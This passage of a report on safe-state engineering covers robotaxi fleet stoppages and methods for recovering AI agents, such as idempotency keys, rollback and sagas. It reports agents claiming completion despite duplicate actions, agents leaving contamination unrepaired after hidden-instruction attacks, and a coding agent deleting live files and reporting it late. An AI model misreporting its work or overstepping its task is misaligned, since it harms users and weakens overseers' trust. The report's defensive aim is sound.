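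The wheel-slip check limited the harm, although it had no way of recognising that a person was trapped. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. But the alarm came four seconds after the car moved off, and the car took another three seconds to stop because this mode slows it gradually. Koopman corrects one of the reports, which describes the response as an immediate stop.

A short wait would have prevented the dragging. Remote staff in Arizona had a video and audio connection within five seconds of the impact, little more than three seconds after the car first stopped. One of them described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified after any detected collision, even if the car blocks traffic. Before the car moves, the system should have located every nearby pedestrian,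 including anyone who might be under the car.

Cruise had a reason to keep its cars moving. In August 2023, a line of its stationary robotaxis had clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach area, and Koopman suspects that criticism of such incidents influenced the design. A company that hears complaints only about stationary cars will tend to build cars that move too soon. However, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, identified the additional movement after a crash as the hazard in its recall letter, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), because such movement can worsen an injury or cause another crash.

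### San Francisco, December 2025

Waiting for remote help works well for one car, but it can fail when a whole fleet needs help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

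Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it has understood the situation. The worker can advise the car but does not drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

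A calculation with invented figures shows how suddenly such a system can seize up. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every two hours of driving. That makes about eight requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a power cut, each car asks once every ten minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute. The queue grows until only 400 cars are still driving and sending 40 requests a minute, which the workers can just handle. The other 600 stand still, each waiting about 15 minutes for an answer.

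With these figures, delays stay short until the cars need help more than once every 25 minutes, then grow quickly. Neither a test with a few cars nor a smaller power cut would reveal the problem, which may explain why Waymo had no warning from the earlier power cuts.

The stationary cars made traffic worse. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles and that he had called the company's chief executive to have the cars removed. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Tow truck operators told reporters they had spent hours moving robotaxis.

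Axios quotes experts who suspected that the power cut had also interrupted the cars' mobile connections, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. More staff would have shortened a backlog but could not have helped a car without a connection. Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in either case, but it also removes some human checks when conditions are unusual.

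Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said this was not a rare edge case, because California often loses power. Koopman called it a preview of what would happen in an earthquake, when blocked streets could lead to deaths.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. The police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The trade site Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that some stopped on the main lanes of the Third Ring expressway. The police said nobody was hurt. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stationary cars.

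金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's later return, describes a passenger who pressed the SOS button, reached an operator within seconds, heard that there was a network fault and got out through a door that opened normally. But 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days after the stoppage, describes a passenger who spent almost two hours on an elevated road and could get no useful help through the button or the screen. Passengers also said that the app still showed their journeys as running normally. An unlocked door is of limited use on an expressway, so a car could reach its safe state without its passengers being safe.

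Nobody has officially confirmed the cause. According to the column in 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered their minimal risk strategy of stopping where they were. The operator's remark about a network fault fits this explanation, and outside experts suspected the same. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation, but in early September Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报.

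If the explanation is right, the rule that stopped the cars may have looked reasonable for any one of them. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 has to stop in traffic once per 1,000 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, one car stops every ten hours on average, and a recovery crew that needs half an hour per car can easily keep up. Now suppose that all 100 cars stop together, once every 1,000 hours. Each car still stops at the same rate, but even two crews would need 25 hours to recover them all. Analysing a single car cannot distinguish between these fleets, so a safety analysis also has to cover anything that could stop many cars at once, such as a shared cloud service.

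The Chinese authorities responded by suspending new licences for driverless vehicles across the whole industry, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. They allowed them again in July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

### Withdrawing from difficult roads

A company can also degrade a whole fleet by narrowing its operating domain, without waiting for each car to recognise a problem. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that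 year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

By leaving the freeways, Waymo avoids both the situations in which its cars had misbehaved and the roads where an emergency stop is most dangerous. It can do this before anyone has found a complete repair. This works only if the problem is tied to particular places or conditions. Cruise's fault could appear after a collision on any street, so limiting its cars to a smaller area would not have contained it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

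In August 2026, Wuhan residents found that they could again order Baidu's cars in some outlying districts. Industry observers described a cautious trial on simple suburban roads, away from the crowded centre. Restarting in the easiest part of the domain is sensible. Spacecraft controllers similarly switch instruments back on one at a time, but they first try to establish what went wrong. Baidu has not published the cause of its failure, so outsiders cannot judge whether the quieter roads make a repeat less likely. A lost connection, for example, could stop a car there too.

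### What the rules now require

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". If a system relies on a person to take over and that person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to such a condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company Autocrypt.

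A more general principle in the UN draft may do more to settle the hard cases. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an automated vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Such a driver would not stop in the middle lane of an expressway after losing a phone signal, but would stop after hitting something and get out to look. The behaviour reported in Wuhan and Cruise's decision to move therefore both fail this standard.

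China has gone further on where a car should stop. Its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard covers Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 vehicles, which must manage without one. Sun Hang, who helped to draft it, says in 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that a Level 3 vehicle should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and a Level 4 vehicle should aim for a safe area clear of traffic. A stable stop in a live lane would achieve neither goal.

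The standard also addresses the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage. According to 凤凰网, the version completed for approval in June required a vehicle with an unstable connection, or without working remote assistance, to find a reasonable course of action using its own onboard system and not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the published final text also covers remote assistance.

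Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require companies to send staff to a stuck driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Each vehicle needs its own remote safety officer by default, but with special approval one officer can supervise up to three. In the San Francisco calculation, one officer for every three vehicles would mean at least 334 remote workers instead of 20, and the larger team could answer more than 660 requests a minute. That would eliminate the backlog, but also much of the saving from removing the drivers. The remote workers still couldn't help if the connection were lost.

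The older Chinese standard, which the new one replaces, required an active automated driving system to bring the vehicle to a standstill when it detected a collision, unless the manufacturer stated otherwise, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). Such a rule needs a minimum duration and a condition for moving again, because a car could otherwise comply by stopping only briefly, as Cruise's car did when it stood still for 0.05 seconds before moving again.

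### The case for stopping anyway

After about 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, an industry insider told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the stop was probably a self-check working as designed and a deliberate strategy to protect people. The argument has some force, because stopping needs the fewest working parts and removes the danger from the car's own movement. It also requires no diagnosis, which is valuable when nobody anticipated the failure. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, whereas one Cruise car seriously injured someone by moving. But those outcomes were partly luck, since a faster vehicle could have hit one of the cars stopped on the expressway.

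Whether stopping is right depends on what the car has lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car standing in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit. After a collision, there may be a 1 in 100 chance that someone is under the car. Waiting one minute for a remote worker to look is 100 times less likely to end in harm than driving off. If the car has lost only its connection and its sensors still work, pulling over might carry a 1 in 100,000 risk, while standing in the lane for half an hour until a crew arrives would carry a risk of about 1 in 330, or 300 times as much.

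The length of the stop matters as much as the decision to stop. If a hundred cars paused for ten seconds, a city's traffic would barely change. During the pause, each car could test its brakes and sensors and confirm that nobody is close by. Cars that passed these checks could then drive to the roadside without asking anyone. Only cars that failed them, or had just hit something, would need to stay where they were.

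## How does a software agent back out of a half-finished task?

Stopping an AI agent can leave its task in a dangerous state, whereas a car stopped at the roadside is usually safe. Suppose the invented online shop has an agent that handles exchanges, and the operator kills it after it has charged a customer for a replacement but before it has ordered the replacement from the warehouse. The agent's lock on the stock record remains in place, so no other program can update the record until someone releases the lock. A courier booking that the agent sent a moment earlier is still crossing the network and will arrive anyway.

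Killing the agent prevents it from starting anything new. To reach a safe state, the shop also has to finish, reverse or mark as unresolved every action the agent already started.

### A merge with an unknown outcome

In Jarmak's example, an agent has to merge a code change into the shared version of a program and then record the step as complete. The code host merges the change at the agent's request, but the agent crashes before it writes the record. A scheduler finds an unfinished step and starts a replacement agent.

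The replacement cannot tell from the record whether the merge happened, the request got lost or the request is still on its way. If it assumes success, the change may never reach the program, but if it assumes failure, it may repeat the action, which would be serious for a payment. Writing the record first doesn't help, because the agent could then crash before the merge and leave a record of a merge that never happened.

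Jarmak killed two versions of a program after each had requested a merge but before it had recorded the result. When restarted, the simple version requested the merge again and reported success. The guarded version had saved a record of the merge before requesting it, and on restarting it found that record with no result. It marked the task as failed and alerted a person instead of requesting the merge again. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no failure rate.

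With some help from the code host, the replacement can often resolve the uncertainty itself:

1. **Stable operation identity.** The first agent saves an identifier for the step, such as "run-42/step-9", and sends it with the request. The replacement sends the same identifier, and the host returns the earlier result instead of merging again. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once, and engineers call such an identifier an idempotency key. A new key for each attempt would look like new work, while a key that named only the customer would block that customer's next genuine purchase.
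2. **Check of the real state.** If the host does not accept keys, the replacement can ask it whether the change is already there.
3. **Refusal of outdated authority.** The first agent may only have been slow, and it may wake up and send another request. The scheduler therefore gives each new owner of the task a higher number, and the host refuses any request with a lower number than the current one. Google's lock service, Chubby, supports this check.

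### An old plan at AWS

In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business suffered a long outage because one of its programs acted on outdated authority. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system involved. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend, and programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan of which servers each address should lead to. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Late on 19 October, they interfered with each other:

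1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began to update the addresses. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
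4. The second Enactor then cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that had just come into use. This emptied the address record and left the system in a state that no Enactor could update.

The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS within 50 minutes, but they had to repair the records by hand, and customers' connections recovered between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m. By then, the program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them. It tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out and rejoined the queue, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Its virtual server rental service returned to normal at 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the failure began.

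Each update was a transaction, which prevented two Enactors from mixing their plans but did not stop an older plan from overwriting a newer one. If the system had stored the current plan's number in the address record and, at the moment of each write, rejected any plan with a lower number, the delay would not have mattered. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said that before turning them back on, it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

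### When checking first is not enough

An agent can also be misled by a check that is perfectly up to date. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this for a request that times out at a service without idempotency keys. The proof compares two situations:

1. In the first, the request is lost. The agent can complete the task only by sending it again, so a policy that always completes the task will do so within some time *T*.
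2. In the second, the request is merely delayed and will take effect after *T*. Until then, every check gives the same result as in the first situation.
3. The policy depends only on what the agent observes, so the agent sends the request again here too. Both requests then take effect.

Waiting solves the problem if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services do. In one of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. With that test's delay distribution, about 13% of requests would still be in transit after an hour.

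Li ran nine AI models through 25,930 episodes on simulated services for billing, email and similar work. A hidden ledger recorded what the services had really done. The most capable models, with instructions to perform each action exactly once, produced these results:

| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in transit when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
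| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

These models usually checked before retrying, which was enough to prevent duplicates when only the reply was lost. Weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of those episodes. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because agents attached a key in 98% of episodes. Asking the agent afterwards would reveal few duplicates, since it reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained one.

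### Recovery before, during and after an action

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery separately from the ability to do the task by running each trial twice, once normally and once with a fault. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. When the service carried out the request but its reply was lost, the models recovered in only 47% of the trials they had completed normally. Simply retrying caused a duplicate action in 53% of all trials.

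Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in 21% and 22% of such trials with simple retries. Adding idempotency keys to their requests raised the combined recovery rate to only 33%, because just 3 of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised the keys. When the researchers added that support to all 12, the rate rose to 97%.

They also moved the fault to different moments in four workflows that consisted of several steps. The table shows how often the commercial models recovered, again counting only trials they had completed normally:

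| Method | Fault before the action | Fault partway through | Reply lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

None of these four workflows used a service that recognised keys, which is why the first two rows are so similar. The middle column is the hardest case because the work is partly done. Checking first worked only in a cloud deployment, where the agent could see which part was already in place. In a Git workflow, a lock file left by the interrupted attempt blocked every further command. In a storage workflow, the service did not show the partial upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. An agent in this position needs to see the partial result and have a permitted way to repair it.

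### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. Rollback suits half-finished work on local files because nobody has to work out which steps the agent completed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and calls rollback the rarest capability.

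A rollback has to undo more than the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting turns from an agent's chat history does not undo file writes or requests to other services. Intermediate calculations can also remain on the server that runs the model, which stores them to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision, even though the text that produced them had been deleted.

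Erasing everything can also cause problems, because the agent may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. That memory can be out of date after a rollback, for example if the agent remembers creating a file that the rollback removed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also identifies this problem.

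Restoring an agent's checkpoint cannot undo what has happened at an outside service, and it can lead the agent to repeat the action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a bank that rejects a transfer if it has already processed one with the same reference. An agent made a payment, crashed and returned to a checkpoint from before the payment. A conventional program would have sent an identical request, which the bank would have rejected. The language model composed a new request with a new reference, so the bank paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without. The reference therefore has to come from a record that the rollback does not change.

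A rollback can also restore a permission that the agent has already used. One agent used a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data, then was rolled back to just before the deletion, so it had the approval again. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it for a different customer in both trials, but a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

Undoing an agent's changes can also erase other people's later work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) let an agent edit a file, added a colleague's later edit and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The colleague's work disappeared in all eight tests. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, preserved it in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged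 for a person to resolve. Similarly, when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, undoing the latest commit in Git removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

### Compensating actions

An agent can reverse its effects on outside services by taking new actions. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this pattern, called a saga, in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. In the shop's exchange, the agent charges the card, reserves the stock and books the courier. If the booking fails, it undoes the earlier steps in reverse order, releasing the stock and then refunding the card.

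*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to AI agents. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken, with the latest on top.

A compensating action can offset the original action but doesn't erase it. A refund returns the customer's money but not any overdraft fee the charge caused. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. A parcel that has left the warehouse has to be returned, and no action can compensate for revealing a secret once someone has read it.

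The agent also needs to know whether a step succeeded before it compensates for it. If it can't tell whether a charge went through, a refund could give away money the shop never received. The refund request can also time out, so it needs its own idempotency key. Sah and colleagues include failures during compensation in their list of faults but have not yet tested them.

### Rebuilding state from an event log

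In event sourcing, a system adds each change to the end of a log instead of overwriting its state, and calculates the current state by replaying the log from the start. If an agent crashes, its replacement can replay the log to find out what the agent had completed.

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, applies this to coding agents. The agents cannot write files. They submit proposals in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks each proposal, logs it, changes the files and recalculates the state of the project. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, shows whether the replayed state matches the stored one. It matched in both trial projects, a web page with 9 tasks and a clinical dashboard on which four agents had completed 31 of 50 tasks. No proposal broke the rules in either project, so the trials reveal little about how the design copes with failures.

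Replaying a log should rebuild the record of what happened without changing anything outside it, so the program has to skip outside requests during a replay, or it will send the emails and payments again. If the program crashes between logging an action and carrying it out, it can't tell from the log whether the action happened, as with the unknown merge. Investigators can use the same log as evidence after a failure.

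### Holding actions back

Delayed release avoids the need to undo an action by postponing its effect. The agent places an email or payment in a queue, and another program sends it after a set time or a further check. If the agent fails in the meantime, the operator can empty the queue. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding outside actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. Railway's delay on deletions works on the same principle.

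The delay gives no protection once the action has left the queue, and it only suits actions whose result the agent doesn't need immediately. An agent that must confirm a payment before shipping a parcel has to wait for the payment or ship without it. The final check has to use current information, because a refund that was correct at noon may be wrong an hour later if a colleague has already paid it. Checking only when the action enters the queue would repeat the delayed Enactor's error.

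### Agents that find the damage and leave it

An operator might ask another agent to do the repair. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of AI model and agent software on 128 simulated tasks, each with hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent had to read. In 21 of the tasks, the agent had to investigate and repair a system that was already contaminated.

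Agents frequently identified the contamination but left the unsafe access token, extension, policy or memory in place. Some wrote a report on the incident without completing the rollback. Bai and colleagues base this on representative runs and give no rate, but their figures for all 128 tasks show a similar gap between recognising a danger and acting on it. With the agent software OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified the risk in 92% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 55%, so at least 47% of runs must have included both. Another AI model assigned these labels. It agreed with independent labels in 86% of sampled cases for detection and 90% for attack success, so the true overlap could be somewhat different.

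A repair agent's report that it has finished should therefore be checked against the system itself, for example by testing whether the old token still works. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose that a task is complete, and a separate read-only program decides whether it is. The paper's records contain no real rollbacks, so it is still unknown whether this improves recovery.

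### Does enough undo make approval unnecessary?

An operator can't reverse everything an agent does, which is a reason to have a person approve some actions in advance. Approval seems wasteful when the agent is editing a private draft with a saved earlier version, because the operator can restore that version. But if a shop's agent emails one customer's order history to another, the shop can only delete its own copy, apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, and the recipient may already have read it. A false message can also lead people to act before the correction arrives.

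Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how far their effects can be reversed:

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | A saved state that the agent can put back, with no outsider having seen the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
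| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | 115 |

In draft ratings of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are classed as irreversible and only 15% as restorable. The draft may be too optimistic, because when Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, the new rating matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and was more cautious for 67.

A tool's name doesn't determine its class either. Closing a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form was reversible in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, which restored the text when the tab was reopened. But Safari reopened the tab with the form empty.

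Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how many approval requests better ways to undo actions would avoid. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted how often each policy would have required a person's approval. A policy based on their classes, which also checked for possible leaks, would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Automatic backups of private files removed only one of the 1,904 requests. All the runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and few of its actions were private file changes. Backups could avoid more requests for a coding agent that works mainly on its own files.

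Undo also works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and in some of the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI, noticing took weeks or months. Requiring approval lets a person stop a mistake before it does damage, but that person can miss it too. If an email contains personal data, the shop could ask for approval and then hold the email for a few minutes, so that the approver has another chance to notice a wrong address.

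## How is time to a safe state measured, and how short must it be?

A response is fast enough if the system reaches a safe state before the failure does unacceptable harm. Holding an email for five minutes prevents a leak only if someone notices the wrong address in that time. A robot arm swinging towards a person may leave less than a second to respond.

### The failure clock

Engineers can time a response by recording four moments:

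1. **Onset:** the failure begins.
2. **First usable alarm:** a person or program receives a warning that it can act on.
3. **Start of the response:** a fallback, a stop or a human takeover takes effect.
4. **Arrival:** the system reaches a safe state.

The time to a safe state runs from the onset of a failure until the system reaches that state. Wang and colleagues' *Towards Safe World Models* defines detection latency as the time from onset to the first usable alarm, and intervention latency as the time from the alarm until the response takes effect. Recovery time runs from when the system enters an unsafe or degraded mode until it returns to its prescribed safe state and operating mode. It can overlap with the other two, so adding all three could count the same time twice.

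An early warning counts as detection only if someone recognises it as an alert, so Knight Capital's emails before the market opened do not count. The system must also stay in the safe state, so the time for Cruise's robotaxi is measured to its final stop, not its brief first one. A car that stops by hitting a wall has not reached a safe state in time, even though it is stationary.

Engineers can also disagree about which state counts as safe, and so about when to stop timing. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) compares the definitions in several documents. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the safe state with the minimal risk condition, while ISO TR 4804 defines them separately. Suppose a car loses one of its two steering systems, slows down within two seconds and parks a minute later. The time to a safe state is two seconds if driving slowly on the remaining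 system counts as reasonably safe, but over a minute if the car must be parked.

### The time before harm

The car safety standard ISO 26262 sets a deadline for the response. Its fault tolerant time interval is the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains. The system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before then:

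detection interval + reaction interval < fault tolerant time interval

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives this rule and notes that delays add up when a function depends on many separate components. Moving the work to one central computer can shorten these delays, but that computer then becomes a single point of failure. Engineers in other industries use a similar deadline. According to a manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments, the general safety standard IEC 61508 calls it the process safety time.

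Suppose a steering fault makes a car drift sideways at 1 m/s, and the car is 0.8 m from the next lane, so the fault tolerant time interval is 0.8 seconds. A program checks the steering every 0.1 seconds and switches to a backup after three failed checks in a row, so detection takes up to 0.3 seconds. If the backup needs 0.4 seconds to end the drift, the total is at most 0.7 seconds, which is within the interval.

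At a drift of 1.25 m/s, the deadline falls to 0.64 seconds and the same design is too slow. Switching after two failed checks would reduce the total to 0.6 seconds, but brief sensor glitches would then trigger the backup more often. Because the standard uses the minimum time, engineers have to plan for the fastest drift and the narrowest gap that could reasonably occur.

The deadline can be uncertain. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers commonly record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. ISO 26262 requires them to divide the interval between the two appropriately but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). In an automated car, the logic that switches from normal driving to the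 fallback must complete every step within this interval, as *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) points out.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so the interval it defines starts with a fault. This also makes the interval hard to apply to unanticipated failures. The Cruise crash, for example, involved no malfunction that could have started the interval. Wang and colleagues' definition still works in such a case because it measures time from the onset of the anomaly or hazard, whatever its cause.

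*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the ISO intervals to networks of connected devices. The system must reach a controlled state before the earliest time it could fail, even if that failure would not injure anyone. Its developers agree on the controlled state in advance, for the setting in which the customer uses the system.

### Damage per second

Many software failures have no single moment at which harm occurs. The damage accumulates until something stops it. If it accumulates at a steady rate *r*, then

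damage = *r* × *T*

where *T* is the time from onset to containment, the moment when no new damage occurs. Containment can come before the safe state. An agent may have stopped deleting files, for example, but still hold a lock that blocks other programs.

If the rate of damage *r*(*t*) changes over time, the total damage is ∫ *r*(*t*) d*t* from onset to containment. Suppose a failure destroys 100 records a second at first and the rate doubles every five seconds. It destroys about 720 records in the first five seconds and 1,440 in the next five, so each second of delay adds more damage than the one before.

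### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair the copies and test them without changing the originals. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding the test environment, which contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them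 and deleted what it found.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stored earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The agent did not tell the developer that it had broken something until after the script had finished.

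If the script worked at a steady pace, it deleted about 468 live files a second. The following table shows how many it would have deleted with a faster response:

| Time to detect | Time to stop | Live files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | Script runs to the end | 48,218 |
| 5 s | 2 s | About 3,280 |
| 1 s | 2 s | About 1,400 |
| 0 s | 2 s | About 940 |
| 0 s | 0.1 s | About 47 |

A seven-second response would have saved 93% of the files and still lost more than 3,000.

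Detecting the failure in five seconds would also have been difficult, because the script was supposed to delete some files. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were intended. If all the deletions took place within the 103 seconds, a monitor that raised an alarm at 7,300 deletions would have done so after about 14 seconds. By then, about 6,300 live files would have been gone, if the intended and unintended deletions were evenly interspersed throughout. A monitor that checked each file's location could have raised an alarm at the first live file.

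### When an alarm comes too late

If the largest acceptable loss is *L*, the time available is *L*/*r*. A developer who could accept losing 100 files would have had 0.21 seconds. Stopping the script takes two seconds in the example, so even an instant alarm would come too late. In general, an alarm cannot keep the loss within *L* if

*r* × time to stop > *L*

A better detector does not help in this case, because detection time does not appear in the inequality. The design needs a limit in place before the failure begins. The operating system could have refused any deletion outside the test environment, as long as it checked each file's real location after following the pointers.

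Engineers can also lower *r*. With a rate limit of ten deletions a second, the system would delete at most 70 files during a seven-second response, although the 7,300 intended deletions would take about 12 minutes. A third option is to increase *L* by keeping a recent remote backup, which would have made losing all 48,218 files an inconvenience. SC Media UK reported that commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for not having one.

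Some failures do all their damage in one step, as when a single request deleted PocketOS's database. An alarm triggered by that request could not have prevented the deletion. A delay like Railway's postpones the harm, which makes an alarm useful.

### When did the failure begin?

In a test, engineers often know when the failure began because they inject the fault themselves, but after a real incident they have to reconstruct it. For the deleted files, timing could start when the agent wrote the faulty script, when the script began to run or when it deleted the first live file. The first deletion is the right starting point for calculating damage, but starting when the agent wrote the script shows how long someone had to find the mistake before it did harm. The choice can change the result from seconds to months, since CrowdStrike's faulty template existed for five months before it crashed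 a customer's computer.

If the monitor's first warning counted as the onset, detection latency would always be zero. Wang and colleagues therefore require someone or something outside the monitor to determine when the anomaly or hazard began. They also recommend reporting the deadline for a safe intervention and any harm that occurred before the alert.

### Runs that never reach safety

Some test runs end before the system reaches a safe state. Statisticians call such a run censored, because its time to a safe state is unknown but longer than the time observed. Suppose engineers watch 100 runs for up to 60 seconds each. In 90 runs, the system reaches a safe state after an average of 5 seconds, and in the other 10 it is still unsafe when the test ends.

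Leaving out the 10 unfinished runs gives an average of 5 seconds, which describes only the successful runs. Counting each unfinished run as 60 seconds raises the average to 10.5 seconds, but this is a lower bound because some of those runs might never have reached safety. The median is still known because more than half the runs finished, but the 99th percentile is known only to be above 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to disclose timeouts and censored runs for this reason.

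If runs end at different times, engineers can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early. Each time a run reaches safety, the method reduces the estimated share still unsafe in proportion to the number of runs under observation:

1. Ten runs begin, and four reach safety after 2 seconds. The share still unsafe is 6/10, or 60%.
2. After 3 seconds, a power cut in the laboratory ends two of the remaining runs. The share stays at 60%, but only four runs are left to observe.
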